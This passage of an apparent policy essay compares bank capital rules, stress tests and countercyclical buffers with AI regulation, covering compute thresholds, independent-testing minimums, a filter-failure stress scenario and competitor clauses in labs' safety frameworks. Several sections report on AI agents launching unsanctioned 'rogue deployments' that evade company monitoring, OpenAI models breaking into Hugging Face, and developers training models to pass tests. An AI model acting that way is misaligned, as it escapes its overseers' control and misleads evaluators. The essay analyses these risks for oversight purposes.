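None of these laws bars a release just because an AI model has crossed the threshold. The EU's goes furthest, since the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But crossing the EU's 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate a model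 below the threshold. A bank cannot avoid the 3 per cent minimum by arguing that its assets are safe.

The duties have not always kept regulators informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

### What a count of operations can miss

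An outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in about 145 days. Chip purchases and electricity use set an upper limit on the compute the developer could have used. A second estimate comes from the AI model itself, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) for each piece of text it reads.

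Training compute is harder to check when the same chips also serve customers or train several models, because an auditor would need the developer's logs. But two auditors with the same logs should get about the same answer, which can't be expected of two people judging whether a model has hidden aims. The developer can also predict training compute before training starts, so a regulator can know in advance that a model will exceed the threshold.

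Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of risk over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they reduce it by two thirds each year, an AI model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models. It can also cover harmless ones, because cheaper chips let more developers cross it with models far behind the best.

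Another cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the operations used to generate training data, but these may be far fewer than the operations used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by including models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

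A developer can also spend compute after training. The same AI model may solve much harder problems if it works on each for hours, or if thousands of copies work together, but its training compute stays the same.

Banks used to have a similar way around leverage limits. The older American ratio counted only assets on the balance sheet, and regulators worried that banks were moving assets off it. The Basel ratio also counts off-balance-sheet commitments, at fixed percentages of at least 10 per cent, so an undrawn credit line of 100 counts as at least 10. A regulator could treat distillation similarly by adding a tenth of the large model's training compute to the small model's. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the small one would count as at least 5 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, even if its own training took only 10²⁴. The choice of a tenth would be arbitrary, but the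 developer could not lower it by presenting its own risk estimates.

### Compute as a filter

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a rough proxy for an AI model's capabilities, and capabilities as a rough proxy for risk. Each step from compute towards risk is closer to what matters but harder to measure. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. Capability thresholds would trigger further safeguards, including a pause.

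This fits the laws above fairly well, but it leaves the binding decisions to capability tests, which developers mostly run themselves. The same paper describes how American nuclear regulators set goals for acceptable risk and use them to decide what to require of plants in general. A similar practice could help with AI. A regulator would use risk estimates once, to write a minimum set of safeguards, and would not reconsider it each time a developer produced a low estimate for a particular model. The minimum might be wrong, but developers could not lower it for their own models.

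Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used compute to schedule safety tests. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute grew fourfold during training, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. The fourfold interval was shorter than the policy's sixfold buffer. If danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should give warning at 100. A model that shows no warning signs at 99 must be tested again by 396, which leaves time to finish the tests as training continues toward 600.

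An outsider could have checked the fourfold testing interval more easily than the sixfold buffer. Anyone with the logs can see whether a developer ran its tests on time, at least if the interval is measured in raw operations, but nobody could confirm that the danger lay at 600 units. Using effective compute made checking harder. It accounted for better algorithms, which raw compute does not, but it relied on the company's own estimate of how much better they were. A regulator could keep the testing interval, measured in raw operations, without claiming to know how far away the danger is.

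### The missing numerator

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its exposure. A compute threshold provides a counterpart only to exposure. It resembles a rule that makes banks with assets above a certain level file more reports but sets no minimum for their capital. To complete the ratio, a regulator would need to require an amount of protection that outsiders can verify and that increases with the size of the deployment.

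*Independent testing* is the easiest to state as a quantity, for example as hours of work, with a fixed level of access, by testers whom the developer neither employs nor chooses. The definition would need to be narrow, so hours from a developer's own staff, though useful, should not count towards this minimum. Basel III similarly put the emphasis back on shareholders' money after investors lost confidence, during the financial crisis, in the more complicated instruments that banks had been counting as capital. Hours don't measure skill, so a regulator would also have to approve the testers.

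*Containment* means limits on what an AI model can reach, such as the internet, the company's production code or its own parameters. An outsider would have to test these barriers, not just read about them, given that Anthropic failed to notice open internet access in one of its own evaluations. *Staged release* means starting with few users and waiting a set time before adding more. It is simple to check and gives people time to notice problems, but it does little about an AI model that causes harm inside the company, or one that the first malicious user could use to do serious harm.

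These three measures have no common unit, so a regulator could not add them up as a bank adds up its capital. More of one may not compensate for less of another, so the regulator would probably have to set a minimum for each. The measures also prevent harm instead of absorbing it as capital does, so calling them a "numerator" is an analogy.

For testing alone, the calculation is simple. Suppose a regulator requires five hours of independent testing for every 10²⁴ operations of training compute. Two developers each plan to release an AI model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, to the same number of users:

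| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent testing under its own safety framework | 200 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Minimum for an AI model of this size | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Testing required | 1,000 hours | 1,600 hours |

Developer A could lower its risk estimate to one in a million and would still have to do 1,000 hours. Developer B has to do more because its own framework requires more, but it could cut 600 hours by lowering its estimate.

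A testing minimum based on training compute also shares the leverage ratio's main drawback, which is that it ignores differences in risk. If A's product only translates documents and B's designs proteins, A does more testing than it needs, much as a bank that trades Treasuries holds more capital than it needs. A might even decide that, since it has to do 1,000 hours of testing anyway, it may as well sell something riskier and more profitable. The American experience suggests setting the minimum low enough that capability thresholds usually require more testing, and keeping it as protection for when those thresholds fail. It also suggests not exempting products that their developers describe as safe.

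Size should also include the number of chips running an AI model, since a model that runs on ten times as many chips can do more damage in a day. These chips are about as easy to count as training operations, and counting them would include some of the compute that developers now spend after training.

The hard part is choosing the five-hour figure. Researchers can compare the 3 per cent minimum with the leverage of banks that failed, and argue that it should be higher. AI has no comparable record of failures, and it isn't obvious that testing should grow in proportion to compute. An AI model with five times the compute would need 5,000 hours under this rule, which might be too little for a new kind of ability or more than the available testers could provide. A regulator could begin by recording how much outside testing each large release had and what went wrong afterwards, including small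 incidents. After some years it would have a rough version of the data that Haldane and Madouros used for banks.

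## What do stress scenarios set by an outsider add?

The output floor, the leverage ratio and the compute threshold all start from what a firm holds or has built. A supervisory stress test starts instead from a severe scenario. An outside authority describes the scenario, assumes that it happens, and estimates how much protection the firm would have left. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is, which is an advantage in AI because there is no record of catastrophes to estimate from, but it also makes the result depend heavily on who chooses the scenario.

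### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests the country's largest banks against a hypothetical recession that it designs. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and included market turmoil and a rise in unemployment of about 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The banks submit detailed data on their loans and securities. The Federal Reserve then uses its own risk models to estimate each bank's income and losses over a little more than two years, and how far its capital ratio would fall.

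Here is the calculation for an invented bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000. The test counts only common equity (essentially shareholders' money), which is the strictest measure of capital.

| | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity before the recession | 120 | 12.0% |
| Income before losses | +40 | +4.0% |
| Losses on loans | −60 | −6.0% |
| Trading and other losses | −12 | −1.2% |
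| Common equity at the lowest point | 88 | 8.8% |

The ratio falls by 3.2 percentage points. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has turned this fall into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

stress capital buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends) and 2.5%

If the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.7 per cent, which is the projected fall of 3.2 points plus the dividends. The buffer is added to a minimum of 4.5 per cent, and the largest and most complex banks also have a surcharge (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Without a surcharge, the invented bank needs 8.2 per cent. If it entered the recession with exactly that much and paid its dividends, the projected fall would leave it at the 4.5 per cent minimum. If the projected fall were only 1.6 points, adding the dividends would give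 2.1 per cent, so the buffer would be set at the 2.5 per cent floor instead.

The buffer does not depend on the bank's own risk estimate. The process used to involve more judgement. From 2011 the Federal Reserve could also stop a bank from paying dividends because it thought the bank planned its capital badly, even if its capital figures were fine. Banks called this subjective, and the 2020 reform dropped it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who formerly led its bank supervision, suggests in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the change made it harder to allow for what is unusual about a particular bank.

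### Nineteen banks in 2009

The first American stress test was an emergency measure. By late 2008 investors doubted most large banks because they could not tell who would bear the losses on mortgages, and the banks had no credible answers. In early 2009 supervisors tested the 19 most important institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. They reported in May that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in this scenario, and that ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital to stay above the minimum.

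Publishing the results mattered because investors learned which banks were short of capital and by how much. Until then they had assumed the worst, which pushed down bank shares and made it harder for banks to raise money. Supervisors also published the scenario and the basic method, so outsiders could judge whether the test was tough enough. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and nine of the ten banks raised the money from private sources within the six months allowed.

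Government support also helped the test succeed. Congress had already given the Treasury money to invest in banks, and other agencies were guaranteeing the banks' funding, so a bank with a bad result could get help. Without that support, the same announcement might have started a run. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, thinks the support played a big part in the test's success. The estimates were also less independent of the banks than they are now, because supervisors reviewed the banks' data and assumptions and only later switched to their own risk models.

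### The recession in which interest rates fall

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Suppose it bought a ten-year bond for 100 that pays 1.5 per cent a year. If market rates rise to 4.5 per cent, the bond is worth about 76, because new bonds pay more. If rates fall to 0.5 per cent, it is worth about 110. Rates rose sharply in 2022. In March 2023 the bank sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

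The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested the bank, and under the rules of the time would not have done so until 2024. The test would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the main scenarios of those years combined a recession with low interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds look like a strength.

More than three years later, this gap remains, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026). The scenario assumes that the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates when unemployment rises. But in a recession that began with an energy shortage, for example, prices might rise so fast that the Federal Reserve kept rates high while borrowers defaulted. The test also counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high, but not all of the value their bonds lose.

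Regulators had imagined something like this. The Federal Reserve has tried a scenario of high inflation and stagnation, and another in which large financial firms outside banking fail, but neither affected any bank's capital requirement. A regulator can therefore miss a danger either by not thinking of it or by leaving it out of the test that sets capital requirements.

The main American test also leaves out contagion, the extra losses that banks cause one another when several are in trouble at once. The Bank of England has studied such effects in a separate exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario. Benjamin's *The future of stress testing* presents this exercise as part of a broader programme of tests.

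### Banks that study for the test

In the late 2010s some American banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the stress test. These "macro hedges" were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and at some banks they reduced projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn, a bank would have had to keep renewing them as the price became prohibitive. Until supervisors dealt with the practice, these banks could improve their test results without becoming much safer.

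A stress test can also become useless if nobody updates it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance American mortgages, had their own official stress test before 2008. Barr says it became formulaic and failed to capture growing risks. Both companies kept passing the test, and then needed about $190 billion of public money.

The supervisor's risk models can also be wrong, and an error in them affects every large bank at once. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed new models. If the new models for loan, trading and operational losses had been used in the 2024 or 2025 stress test, banks' capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, a difference worth about $115 billion, according to Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. The Federal Reserve expected a new way of projecting banks' income to offset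 most of this difference. Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because the projections would rely on estimates from the banking industry, which would then have a reason to make them optimistic.

Whoever is right about the offset, the way the supervisor estimates losses could change the projected fall in the same banks' capital ratio, in the same recession, by a full percentage point in either direction. The total projected fall in recent tests has been only 1.6 to 2.8 points, so an independent margin can still be badly wrong.

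### What the Federal Reserve changed in September 2026

Banks had long complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve calculated the figures that determined their capital. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argued that opaque risk models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results (Hintze, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve adopted two new rules by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

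Under the first rule, the Federal Reserve will ask for public comments each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its risk models. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count. Under the second rule, starting in 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest stress test results. The Federal Reserve expects this to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half, with no material effect on their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

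A good argument for the first rule is that a capital requirement has legal force, so a bank should be able to find out whether the requirement is based on a mistake. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current head of supervision, said in February that public comments would help the Fed "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". Banking groups say the reforms will make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital.

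Barr, who cast the vote against, had set out ten objections when the Federal Reserve proposed the disclosures. He argued that banks would complain only about the parts of a risk model that overstate losses, so each round of comments would tend to lower requirements. Banks could also move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and if many chose the same assets, the test would create a new danger. The Federal Reserve also could not take the details back once it had published them.

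The worry about one-sided comments seems well founded, because few people outside the banks have enough at stake to study the details. When the Federal Reserve first asked for public comment on its scenarios, for the 2026 test, it received five. The two market shocks, however, should make it somewhat harder for a trading bank to prepare for one particular crash.

Consultation also takes time. Under the timetable it proposed in 2025, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final ones by 15 February and the risk models by 15 May (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, 2025). In February 2026 it froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that it could consider comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented from the freeze, arguing that the test was already stagnating (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension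 and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

Averaging does more harm when risk is rising steadily than when results vary by chance and high years offset low ones. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from 2 points one year to 4 the next, the average is 3, so its buffer will be a point smaller than the latest test calls for.

The 2026 results came out in June, while buffers were frozen. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in the scenario, compared with 2.8 in 2024. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. All the banks passed, and 鲍 reports that they then returned a record amount to shareholders. But the Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement to higher projected income, helped by high long-term interest rates, and finds no fall in projected losses. The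 good results therefore come partly from how the test treats interest rates, the same weakness that Silicon Valley Bank exposed.

Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital. A regulation would fix the buffer instead, at 2.5 per cent for most large banks and probably higher for those that trade a lot. The Federal Reserve could then keep its risk models private, run several scenarios a year, and continue to publish each bank's results. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants a flexible test that supervisors use to find weaknesses. Fixed buffers would suit each bank less well, but separating the test from capital requirements still looks sensible, because banks have much less reason to game a test or sue over it when it doesn't determine their dividends.

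### Two weeks without safeguards

A regulator could run a similar test on a deployed AI model. If a chatbot's developer uses a separate filter to block requests for help with weapons, the scenario could be that the filter stops working and nobody repairs it for two weeks. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, so two weeks is not an extreme assumption. The result would not depend on the developer's estimate of the chance of such a failure, even if that estimate were one in a thousand.

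Four figures determine how much harm the chatbot could do in that time. The numbers here are invented:

| Figure | Who supplies it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that the filter normally blocks | An auditor with access to the developer's logs | 500 a day |
| Share of them that the AI model answers without the filter | Outside testers, using a copy with the filter off | 4% |
| Growth in such requests as word of the failure spreads | The regulator, as part of the scenario | Triple in the second week |
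| Time the developer takes to notice and restrict access | Outside testers, in an unannounced drill | 3 days |

The AI model would give 20 dangerous answers a day in the first week and 60 a day in the second, or 560 in all. If the developer noticed and restricted access after three days, the model would give only 60 in total.

For the drill, testers could switch off the filter on a small part of the service that is closed to customers, send it harmless requests that the filter should block, and time how long the staff take to notice. A developer would have a reason to allow the drill, because if it refused, the regulator would give it no credit for fast detection and would use the figure of 560.

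Suppose the regulator sets a ceiling of 100 answers. A developer that passed the drill would be well below it. One that did not pass could get under the ceiling by serving only about 18 per cent of its current users, since dangerous requests should be roughly proportional to the number of users. It could instead add a second filter that stops 85 per cent of what gets past the AI model's own refusals, which would bring the total down to 84. The second filter should count only if it would keep working when the first fails. If both run on the same software, one faulty update could disable both.

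As with the stress capital buffer, the limit in this example varies smoothly with the result. But counting dangerous answers gives them all the same weight, and a single answer might be enough to help someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The regulator would need another trigger for such cases. Outside experts could read a sample of the answers, and if even one would seriously help a novice, the developer could not release the AI model generally until the developer added a second, separate safeguard.

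A developer could also train the AI model to pass this particular test, much as banks bought macro hedges. Earlier work applying lessons from bank stress tests to AI has emphasized secrecy for this reason. It cites the credit rating agencies, which before 2008 helped design some of the securities they later rated.

If a limit on deployment depended on the result, developers would demand to see the test, as banks did. Disclosure would be less of a problem for an AI regulator than for the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve reuses its risk models, so publishing them gives away much of next year's test. An AI regulator could publish the requests after each round and write new ones. It could also announce the ceiling in advance but keep secret which safeguard would fail.

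### What four developers agreed to

Inside a company, the safeguard that fails might be the monitoring of AI agents that write code and run experiments. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined a related scenario, a "rogue deployment", at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents runs on its own without any human knowing about it or permitting it.

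Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI model, including the record of its reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded the agents plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected that the agents could plausibly make such deployments substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

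The questions about means and opportunity resemble a stress test. The question about motive differs because it is partly about how likely the agents are to make an attempt, whereas in a stress test METR would assume that they tried.

The 2009 test differed more in what the public learned. Supervisors named the ten banks that were short of capital and gave them six months to prepare a plan. METR described the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without anyone outside knowing. It could also have that information removed or made anonymous. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR says it did not design the pilot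 to provide robust accountability. The pilot's terms were probably the most that four competitors would accept voluntarily. A regulator with legal powers could keep METR's method and publish a result for each company.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Someone still has to decide which disasters to test for and how much damage they would do. The US government already has a way of doing this for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires all but very small insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI.

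In the 2026 terrorism scenario, hijackers blow up a cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of structure it affects. The insurers divide their estimated losses into six categories, including what they would pay and what the government would cover. More than 90 per cent of the relevant insurers usually respond. Losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

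Insurers can take part in such an exercise without understanding an AI model, because they are given the damage to assess. They might be told, for example, that hospitals in three states have lost their records for ten days, and they already estimate losses of that kind. Carpenter and colleagues also expect that having to estimate a scenario's losses will calm exaggerated fears. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the one for terrorism.

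An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), gives the theory. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves some catastrophes from the third group to the second. Insurers then estimate their cost and, in this version, their probability. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writing and the estimation independent. One reason to do so is that a writer who also has to estimate probabilities may leave out scenarios that seem too unlikely to defend.

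Stress tests avoid having to estimate how likely a disaster is, but putting a price on the risk requires that estimate. If an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, the fair yearly price of insuring against it is $500 million if it happens once in 200 years and $50 million if it happens once in 2,000. Nobody can tell which frequency is right. Trout (2024) proposes that a government agency estimate the harm from various AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run, priced according to risk. The agency would be independent of the developers, but it would have the same difficulty estimating the odds. An estimate of damage alone seems more useful for setting limits, because it can show which safeguards and repairs would reduce the damage most.

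The insurance industry may not be much help beyond that. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without being able to check how well their customers controlled it. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster without agreeing to pay for it, but their estimates mainly cover losses under their own policies. A regulator would have to ask other experts about deaths among uninsured people, or about AI agents that nobody can shut down.

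## Should margins grow when AI capabilities grow fast?

Margins that depend on current conditions tend to shrink in good times. The countercyclical buffer is meant to prevent this by requiring banks to hold extra capital while credit grows unusually fast, which regulators release in a downturn. But regulators have found it hard to tell when to raise the buffer, and many now keep some of it in place in normal times. This experience favours a permanently higher margin for AI over one that depends on detecting a surge in capabilities, though a temporary addition for unfamiliar abilities could also help.

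### Why capital requirements fall in a boom

Few borrowers default in a boom, so banks' estimates of default risk fall, and the Basel II formula turns lower estimates into lower capital requirements. In the earlier mortgage example, halving the estimate cut the requirement by 38 per cent. If a recession pushes the estimate back to its original level, the requirement rises by about 61 per cent just as losses are using up the bank's capital. The bank's easiest response is to lend less, which deepens the recession, and all of this can happen even if every estimate is honest.

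The countercyclical buffer can add up to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets to a bank's capital requirement. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), its main purpose is to keep banks able to lend when a boom ends badly, and any slowing of the boom is a side benefit. Authorities give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but a reduction takes effect at once.

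To help authorities choose the rate, the committee compares total lending to households and companies with the size of the economy:

credit-to-GDP gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − long-term trend of that ratio

The guide suggests no buffer up to a gap of 2 points and the full 2.5 per cent from 10 points. In between it follows a straight line, which the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* writes as:

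buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 therefore gives 1.25 per cent, or capital of 12.5 for a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000. The committee chose the two thresholds by studying past crises. It wanted the lower one to give two or three years' warning of a major crisis without requiring extra capital in normal times.

Here is what the guide would have suggested for the United Kingdom, using the committee's figures:

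| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| First quarter of 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have given useful warning of this crisis, but it would not have helped authorities decide when to release the buffer. In early 2009 the gap was still widening, because GDP was shrinking while credit kept growing. The committee therefore tells authorities to look at other evidence too, such as market prices and banks' losses.

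The trend is also a problem because it gives more weight to recent years, so a long boom pulls it up and makes the gap look smaller, as the ECB (2019) points out. In the British figures, the trend rose by 25 points in four and a half years. The trend also stays high long after a crisis, which can hide the start of the next boom. The gap can also fail to signal a crisis that comes from abroad. Germany's gap averaged about −11 in the year before the 2007 crisis reached its banks. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

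### What regulators did with the buffer

Just before the pandemic, only eight of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a countercyclical capital buffer or had announced one, according to the committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). Seven of the eight released some or all of it in early 2020. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5 per cent to zero, and the United Kingdom from 1 per cent to zero.

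None of the releases up to 2022 followed the end of a credit boom, the event the committee had designed the buffer for. Authorities also paid little attention to the guide when they raised their buffers. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* finds that European authorities followed neither the credit-to-GDP gap nor the other indicators the EU's systemic risk board had recommended.

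The United States had no buffer to release. In 2019 Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argued that American capital requirements were already high enough for normal ups and downs, so the buffer should be zero most of the time (reported in ABA Banking Journal). Lael Brainard, another governor, cast the only vote against keeping it at zero that March, according to the Regulatory Report. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) voted to keep it at zero again in December 2020. Quarles's argument is reasonable if the permanent requirements are high, but they have since come down in some respects, as with the 2025 cut to the leverage requirement.

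Some banks lent more after the buffer releases of 2020. Bedayo and Galán (2024) studied 170 banks in 25 EU countries in *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit*. Among the banks with the least capital to spare, a release raised the growth rate of lending by up to 0.65 percentage points, and the effect lasted about three quarters. Building up the buffer beforehand had reduced lending only briefly, and only at the most constrained banks.

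The Basel Committee is more cautious. It found that cuts in capital requirements generally supported lending in the pandemic, but that the evidence for this buffer was weaker, perhaps because so few countries had used it. Governments were also supporting borrowers at the time, which makes the buffer's effect hard to isolate. In one study the committee cites, only a few banks had lowered their own capital targets after the releases, so it seems that many banks kept the capital. A bank may do this because it expects the requirement to return or needs the same capital to meet another rule.

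### A buffer for normal times

Many authorities have decided not to wait for a boom before requiring banks to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that have adopted, or are adopting, a buffer that stays above zero even when risks are neither high nor low. The target is 2 per cent in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland, and 1 per cent in most of the others.

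One reason is that authorities doubt they can spot a dangerous boom in time. Another is that financial stress often has nothing to do with credit. Esho and colleagues count at least 15 episodes of stress since the 2007–2008 crisis, most of which began outside the financial system. The Bank of England also estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending, so even perfect use of the Basel guide, which has a maximum of 2.5 per cent, would have fallen short.

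The new approach does not always require more capital overall. When the Bank of England raised its normal rate from 1 to 2 per cent, it reduced other requirements to offset the increase. The ESRB (2025), the EU's systemic risk board, reports that the European authorities using this approach do not expect it to raise requirements at the peak of a boom. The approach gives them a buffer that is already in place when something goes wrong.

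### Pressure to release when a rival moves ahead

AI safety frameworks do not have quite the same problem as bank capital rules, because on paper they require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Their difficulty comes from competition, since a developer loses most by waiting when a rival has just moved ahead. At such times, its own newest model may also be the one that testers understand least.

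Some frameworks make room for this pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework considers what happens if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
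- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face breach, so this wording may not last.

Anthropic deals with the same situation partly by requiring its board and trust to approve such a decision beforehand. This makes the argument about competitors harder to use but still allows it. Mehta notes that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

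There is a good argument for such clauses. If a careless company already offers a dangerous ability to everyone, a careful one may prevent very little harm by withholding it, and may lose the income and influence it would have used to make AI safer. But the argument becomes dangerous when several developers use it. Suppose one unprotected AI model gives an attacker a 10 per cent chance of success, and each further unprotected model adds one percentage point. Five more developers could each truthfully say that their release made little difference, but together they would raise the chance to 15 per cent.

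OpenAI's last condition limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on its least careful rival. If the rival's filter stops 40 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own to stop only 50 per cent and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk might still rule out such a large cut, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

Bank regulators avoid this problem by applying the same buffer to every bank that lends in a country, including banks that did nothing to cause the boom. Other countries' regulators impose that buffer, up to 2.5 per cent, on their own banks' loans there, so foreign banks cannot undercut local ones. An AI regulator could similarly apply an increased margin to every developer that serves customers in its market. No developer could then justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor the rule had missed, unless that competitor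 had published its model's weights abroad for anyone to download.

### Mehta's Capability Surge Index

Mehta proposes tightening requirements when the whole industry advances quickly and relaxing them when it slows. The signal would be a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the leading developers' combined effective compute-at-risk (training compute multiplied by autonomy and reach) has been growing. Two other inputs respond faster: whether AI models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds set in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta would measure growth over weeks to a few quarters, since AI advances much faster than credit grows.

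As with the Basel guide, an official body would have to refer to the index when explaining its decision but could still choose a different requirement. Europe's experience suggests that officials may largely ignore such a guide. Mehta also does not say which index values should lead to which requirements.

The index's main input has a more basic flaw. It can fall when capabilities grow, because the autonomy scale described earlier is relative to the most autonomous system. Suppose two developers each have a system trained with 10²⁶ operations, with a reach of 0.2 and the maximum autonomy of 1. Their combined score is 4 × 10²⁵. If one developer then doubles its system's autonomy, that system still scores 1 for autonomy, while the other drops to 0.5, and the combined score falls to 3 × 10²⁵. The two faster inputs might still reflect the growth, but it would be better to measure autonomy and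 reach against a fixed reference system.

Mehta accepts that the index cannot distinguish real acceleration from competitive racing or the spread of ideas between companies. This seems a smaller problem, because more testing could be worthwhile in any of these cases. Mehta also worries that developers might hide progress or rush to pass a milestone before the rules tighten, and so prefers gradual changes based on past growth. But a regulator that measures growth over a longer period will respond later to a sudden jump.

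### A capability gap of five points, or less

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a simpler candidate. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169.

A rise of five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Whether it counts as a surge depends on when it happened:

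capability gap = best score − the score that the trend predicts for that date

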